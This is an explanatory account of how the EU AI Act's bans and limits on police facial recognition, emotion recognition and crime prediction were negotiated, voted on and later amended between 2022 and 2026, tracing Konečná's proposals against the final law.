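The Council's common position of 6 December 2022 was further from Konečná's demands than the Commission's proposal. It kept all three exceptions for live RBI and widened two of them. A threat to life or physical safety no longer had to be imminent, and the Council added threats to health and to critical infrastructure. Police could also use live RBI to look for suspects in crimes outside the European arrest warrant list if national law set a maximum sentence of at least five years. The Council proposed no ban on post RBI, emotion recognition or crime prediction, and it excluded national security from the act, as the final law does.

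Supporters of a ban had anticipated this outcome. On 8 November 2022, ten MEPs from four groups hosted a meeting with civil society organisations in Parliament, with Konečná and Cornelia Ernst as the hosts from The Left, according to Greens/EFA's *Stopping Biometric Mass Surveillance in Europe* (2022). The meeting took place seven months before Parliament adopted its mandate, and was an attempt to shape Parliament's position. It ended with "several commitments" to refuse any trilogue deal without a ban on biometric mass surveillance, according to Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*. Breyer did not say who made the commitments, and he did not list Konečná among the speakers.

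Brando Benifei told the meeting that the Council had "a very different stance" and that Parliament therefore had to propose a very comprehensive ban. He seems to have expected to concede part of it. Svenja Hahn, the liberal group's shadow rapporteur in IMCO, said she did not take it for granted that the ban would survive, because the member states wanted biometric surveillance tools. She said only Germany opposed them, because of its coalition agreement. The Council decides such matters by qualified majority, so one government cannot block a law.

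### Three days in December

The last round of talks ran from 6 to 8 December 2023 and took about 36 hours. On the final day, 70 civil society groups and 34 experts urged the negotiators not to legalise discriminatory police AI, in a letter in Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023). They also complained that governments and the security industry were putting pressure on Parliament's side.

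The talks were closed, so some of the reasons for Parliament's retreat have to be inferred. Without a deal, there would have been no EU ban on live RBI at all, and the European election of June 2024 left little time for another attempt. Parliament's negotiators were also defending a ban that many of its members had opposed, including the EPP, which had wanted much the same exceptions as the Council. Amnesty International's *Bloc’s decision to not ban public mass surveillance in AI Act* blamed Parliament for giving in to the member states. That is partly fair, but some of the pressure came from inside Parliament.

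As announced, the deal allowed live remote biometric identification with court approval, at certain times and places, to find victims of abduction and trafficking, prevent terrorism and find suspects in serious crimes. Police could search recordings only for people convicted or suspected of serious crimes, according to Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*. The rule on recordings was still fairly close to Parliament's mandate.

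### The dispute over recorded footage

The negotiators left the exact wording to technical meetings in December and January, according to ECNL's *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). The Council drafted a full text by 22 December. In January 2024, Hahn objected that the text let police use facial recognition on recordings without court approval, which the deal had not allowed. She called this an "attack on civil rights", according to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*.

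Breyer also wrote in *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe* that the limit to serious crimes had been removed, although Parliament's press release had announced that limit. He said cities could now use facial recognition to remove homeless people for trespassing or to prosecute people who spray graffiti.

The final law confirms much of both complaints. Article 26, which sets the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems, refers to "a criminal offence" without requiring it to be serious. It does require authorisation, except for the first identification of a suspect.

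Member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024. The Commission then reminded governments that they could adopt stricter national rules on facial and emotion recognition, according to Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*. A national parliament could therefore still impose on its own police the ban on retrospective remote biometric identification (post RBI) that Konečná had wanted for the whole EU.

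### The final rules

#### Live RBI

Article 5 bans live RBI in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, unless it is strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- a targeted search for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
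- finding or identifying a suspect in one of 16 listed types of crime, such as murder, rape, drug trafficking or armed robbery, where the maximum sentence is at least four years.

Police may use live RBI only if their country has passed a law permitting it, and only to confirm the identity of the particular person they are looking for, within limits of time and place. A court or an independent administrative authority must approve each use beforehand. In an urgent case, police may start first and apply for approval within 24 hours, but if it is refused they must stop at once and delete the results. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and notify two national supervisory bodies of each use.

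These conditions are tighter than those in the Commission's 2021 proposal, which relied on the 32 offences in the European arrest warrant list and a three-year threshold. The ban in Parliament's mandate probably helped to tighten them. But the cameras still scan every passer-by. The final ban also applies only to law enforcement, whereas Parliament's applied to all users of the technology. A supermarket that matches customers' faces at the door therefore does not breach Article 5, though it must comply with data protection law and the duties for high-risk systems.

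#### Post RBI

The Act classifies post RBI as a high-risk use instead of prohibiting it. Under Article 26, police searching recordings for a particular suspect or convicted person must obtain authorisation from a court or an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They can apply up to 48 hours after they start. They don't need authorisation for the "initial identification" of a potential suspect if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

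This exception covers what is probably the most common reason to run such a search, since investigators usually use facial recognition when they have an image of a suspect but don't know the person's name. The authorisation rule matters more once they know who the suspect is and want to find that person in other recordings.

Some limits apply to every police use of retrospective remote biometric identification (post RBI). Each search must be strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence. Police may not use the technology in an untargeted way, with no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a threat of an offence or the search for a missing person. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on a match alone, and they must record each use in the police file.

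#### Emotion recognition

Article 5 bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Konečná's softer amendment had a similar exception, for health and research uses, but would have applied in every setting. The final law still allows a call centre to use AI to infer emotions from its customers' voices, but not from its operators'.

Parliament's mandate had also banned emotion recognition in policing and border management, but the deal removed both bans. The Act instead classes lie detectors and similar tools as high-risk when police or border authorities use them. Pupils therefore have more protection from emotion recognition than criminal suspects or asylum seekers at the border. AlgorithmWatch, a digital rights organisation, complained that member states had left people without protection "in situations where they would need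 it most".

A recital in the final act supports part of the scientific case for a wider ban. It refers to "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of systems that infer emotions, which was Marcel Kolaja's objection.

#### Crime prediction

The final ban covers AI that assesses the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or on their personality traits and characteristics. It does not apply to systems that help a human assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

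The word "solely" weakens Konečná's demand the most, because a developer who combines a profile with other evidence can argue that the system falls outside the ban and is merely high-risk. The ban also covers only forecasts about individuals, so police can still use forecasts about places, which her amendment would have covered.

| Practice | Konečná's amendments, 2022 | Parliament's mandate, 2023 | Final law, 2024 |
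|---|---|---|---|
| Live RBI in public places | Ban on sale and on use by anyone | Ban on use by anyone | Ban on police use, with three exceptions |
| Post RBI in public places | Ban on sale and on use by anyone | Ban, except for police pursuing serious crime with a judge's authorisation | High-risk; open to police for any crime, sometimes without authorisation |
| Emotion recognition | Ban everywhere | Ban in policing, border management, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
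| Crime prediction | Ban on police and justice forecasts about people, groups or places | Ban on systems based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour | Ban on assessing individuals solely from profiling or personality traits |

### One demonstration under three sets of rules

Suppose 2,000 people march through a city centre and one of them breaks a shop window. A street camera records the march, and the next day police want to compare faces in the recording with their database of custody photographs.

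Konečná's amendments would have barred the police from using biometric software to identify any of the marchers for any purpose, including the one who broke the window. They would have had to find the offender through witnesses or by publishing a picture.

Under Parliament's mandate, police would have needed a judge's authorisation, and the search would have had to concern a serious crime. A broken window would almost certainly not have qualified, so the result would have been the same. If someone had planted a bomb during the march, a judge could have approved a search for that person.

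Under the final law, if a recording shows someone breaking a window, police can run that person's face through a database without asking a judge, because the search is based on an objective fact directly linked to the offence. If they identify the person and then want to trace them through footage from other days, they need authorisation, but they can start up to 48 hours before applying for it.

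Police cannot lawfully identify all 2,000 marchers just to find out who attended. It is less clear whether they could identify the 50 people standing near the shop as possible accomplices or witnesses, because that search is linked to an offence and the rule against untargeted use may not stop it. Police would have to show that the search was strictly necessary, but a court might examine that only much later, if at all. Breyer had this kind of case in mind when he warned that the law did not rule out facial recognition among demonstrators, as after the G20 summit in Hamburg.

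Police could not have used live RBI to catch the same person during the march, because breaking a window is not one of the 16 listed types of crime. That list does not apply if they wait and use RBI on the recording. Short delays still count as live use, but this rule prevents only the crudest evasion.

### Defence and criticism of the compromise

Benifei said of the talks that "the effort was worth it", and told the committees in February 2024 that Parliament's team had worked for the best possible result. Tudorache argued that the act gave citizens strong safeguards against abuse of technology by public authorities, according to the European Parliament's announcement of the deal. They could cite a longer list of bans than the Commission's, including one on building face databases by untargeted scraping. The Centre for Democracy & Technology Europe, a civil liberties group, said the final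 negotiations had lost ground on human rights but that the result was better than the first version, according to Biometric Update's *AI Act passes EU parliament, arguments on implementation and implications heat up*.

Amnesty International rejected facial recognition under any conditions, citing its research in New York, Hyderabad and the Occupied Palestinian Territories as evidence that no safeguards can prevent the harm. That research is relevant to the technology's effects on people, but none of those places had the act's rules, so it cannot establish whether those rules would work. Amnesty also objected that European companies could still export systems that the act bans in the EU. Konečná's proposed ban on selling remote biometric identification systems might have limited such exports, depending on how courts interpreted it.

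The Pirate members argued instead that the act would encourage what Parliament had set out to forbid. In his *Pirates*, Patrick Breyer called it an "instruction manual" for biometric mass surveillance, and Kolaja said that national governments had in effect inserted a legal framework for such surveillance. Breyer had earlier warned of permanent live surveillance, and he now added that more than 6,000 people were wanted under European arrest warrants for the listed offences.

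The warning overstates what the text permits, because each use must be limited in time and place and aimed at finding a particular person. It may still prove accurate in practice if judges approve requests readily. The charge of legalisation is also only partly right. According to a recital, the act is not itself a legal basis for police to process personal data, which is close to what one of Konečná's amendments had sought. But a government that wants live facial recognition can now copy the act's list of purposes and conditions into national law, knowing that the EU accepts them.

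### The vote of March 2024

Parliament approved the act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Konečná voted against it, according to the roll-call record. Her group, The Left, cast 21 of the 46 votes against, including hers and Ernst's, while four of its members voted in favour and four abstained.

There is no known explanation from Konečná for her vote. The loss of the ban on live RBI would have been reason enough, but she had already opposed the stronger 2023 text, partly over AI in the workplace, so her vote cannot be attributed to the December deal alone.

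Other MEPs' votes show more clearly which way the deal had moved. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish EPP member who had voted against the committee text in May 2023, voted for the final act. So did Jeroen Lenaers, Geoffroy Didier and Javier Zarzalejos, who had spoken for the exceptions in plenary. Six of the ten MEPs who had hosted the November 2022 meeting, including Benifei, also voted in favour. Hahn abstained, and Breyer, Ernst and Konečná voted against. The six could say that the act did contain a ban, though not the one the meeting had called for.

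Konečná was one of five Czech members to vote against. The others were three Pirates, including Kolaja, and Ivan David of the far-right Identity and Democracy group.

### The law since 2024

The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that breach them have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined, so police forces that breach the bans may not face fines.

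The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In June 2026 Parliament approved a regulation amending the act, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, and the Council was expected to adopt it before 2 August. The regulation postpones the duties for systems on the act's high-risk list, including those for biometrics and law enforcement, to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* (2026). The recitals of the Council of the EU's *Nařízení Evropského parlamentu a Rady, kterým se mění nařízení (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) attribute the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations in the member states.

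The delay appears to cover post RBI as well, because RBI is on that list and the authorisation rule is in Article 26, among the duties for high-risk systems. If so, only national law and data protection law would limit how police in the demonstration case search recordings until December 2027. Forces with older systems may have longer, since the act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make existing systems comply.

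The amending regulation also extends the list of prohibited practices to AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images. Kokalari was one of the regulation's two rapporteurs. Konečná, by then a non-attached member, tabled Amendment 30 alone, according to the European Parliament's *Amendementen 25* (2026). The amendment would have deleted a recital that justified extending small firms' concessions to somewhat larger companies, and did not concern surveillance. It is unclear whether she also tried to reopen the biometric bans.
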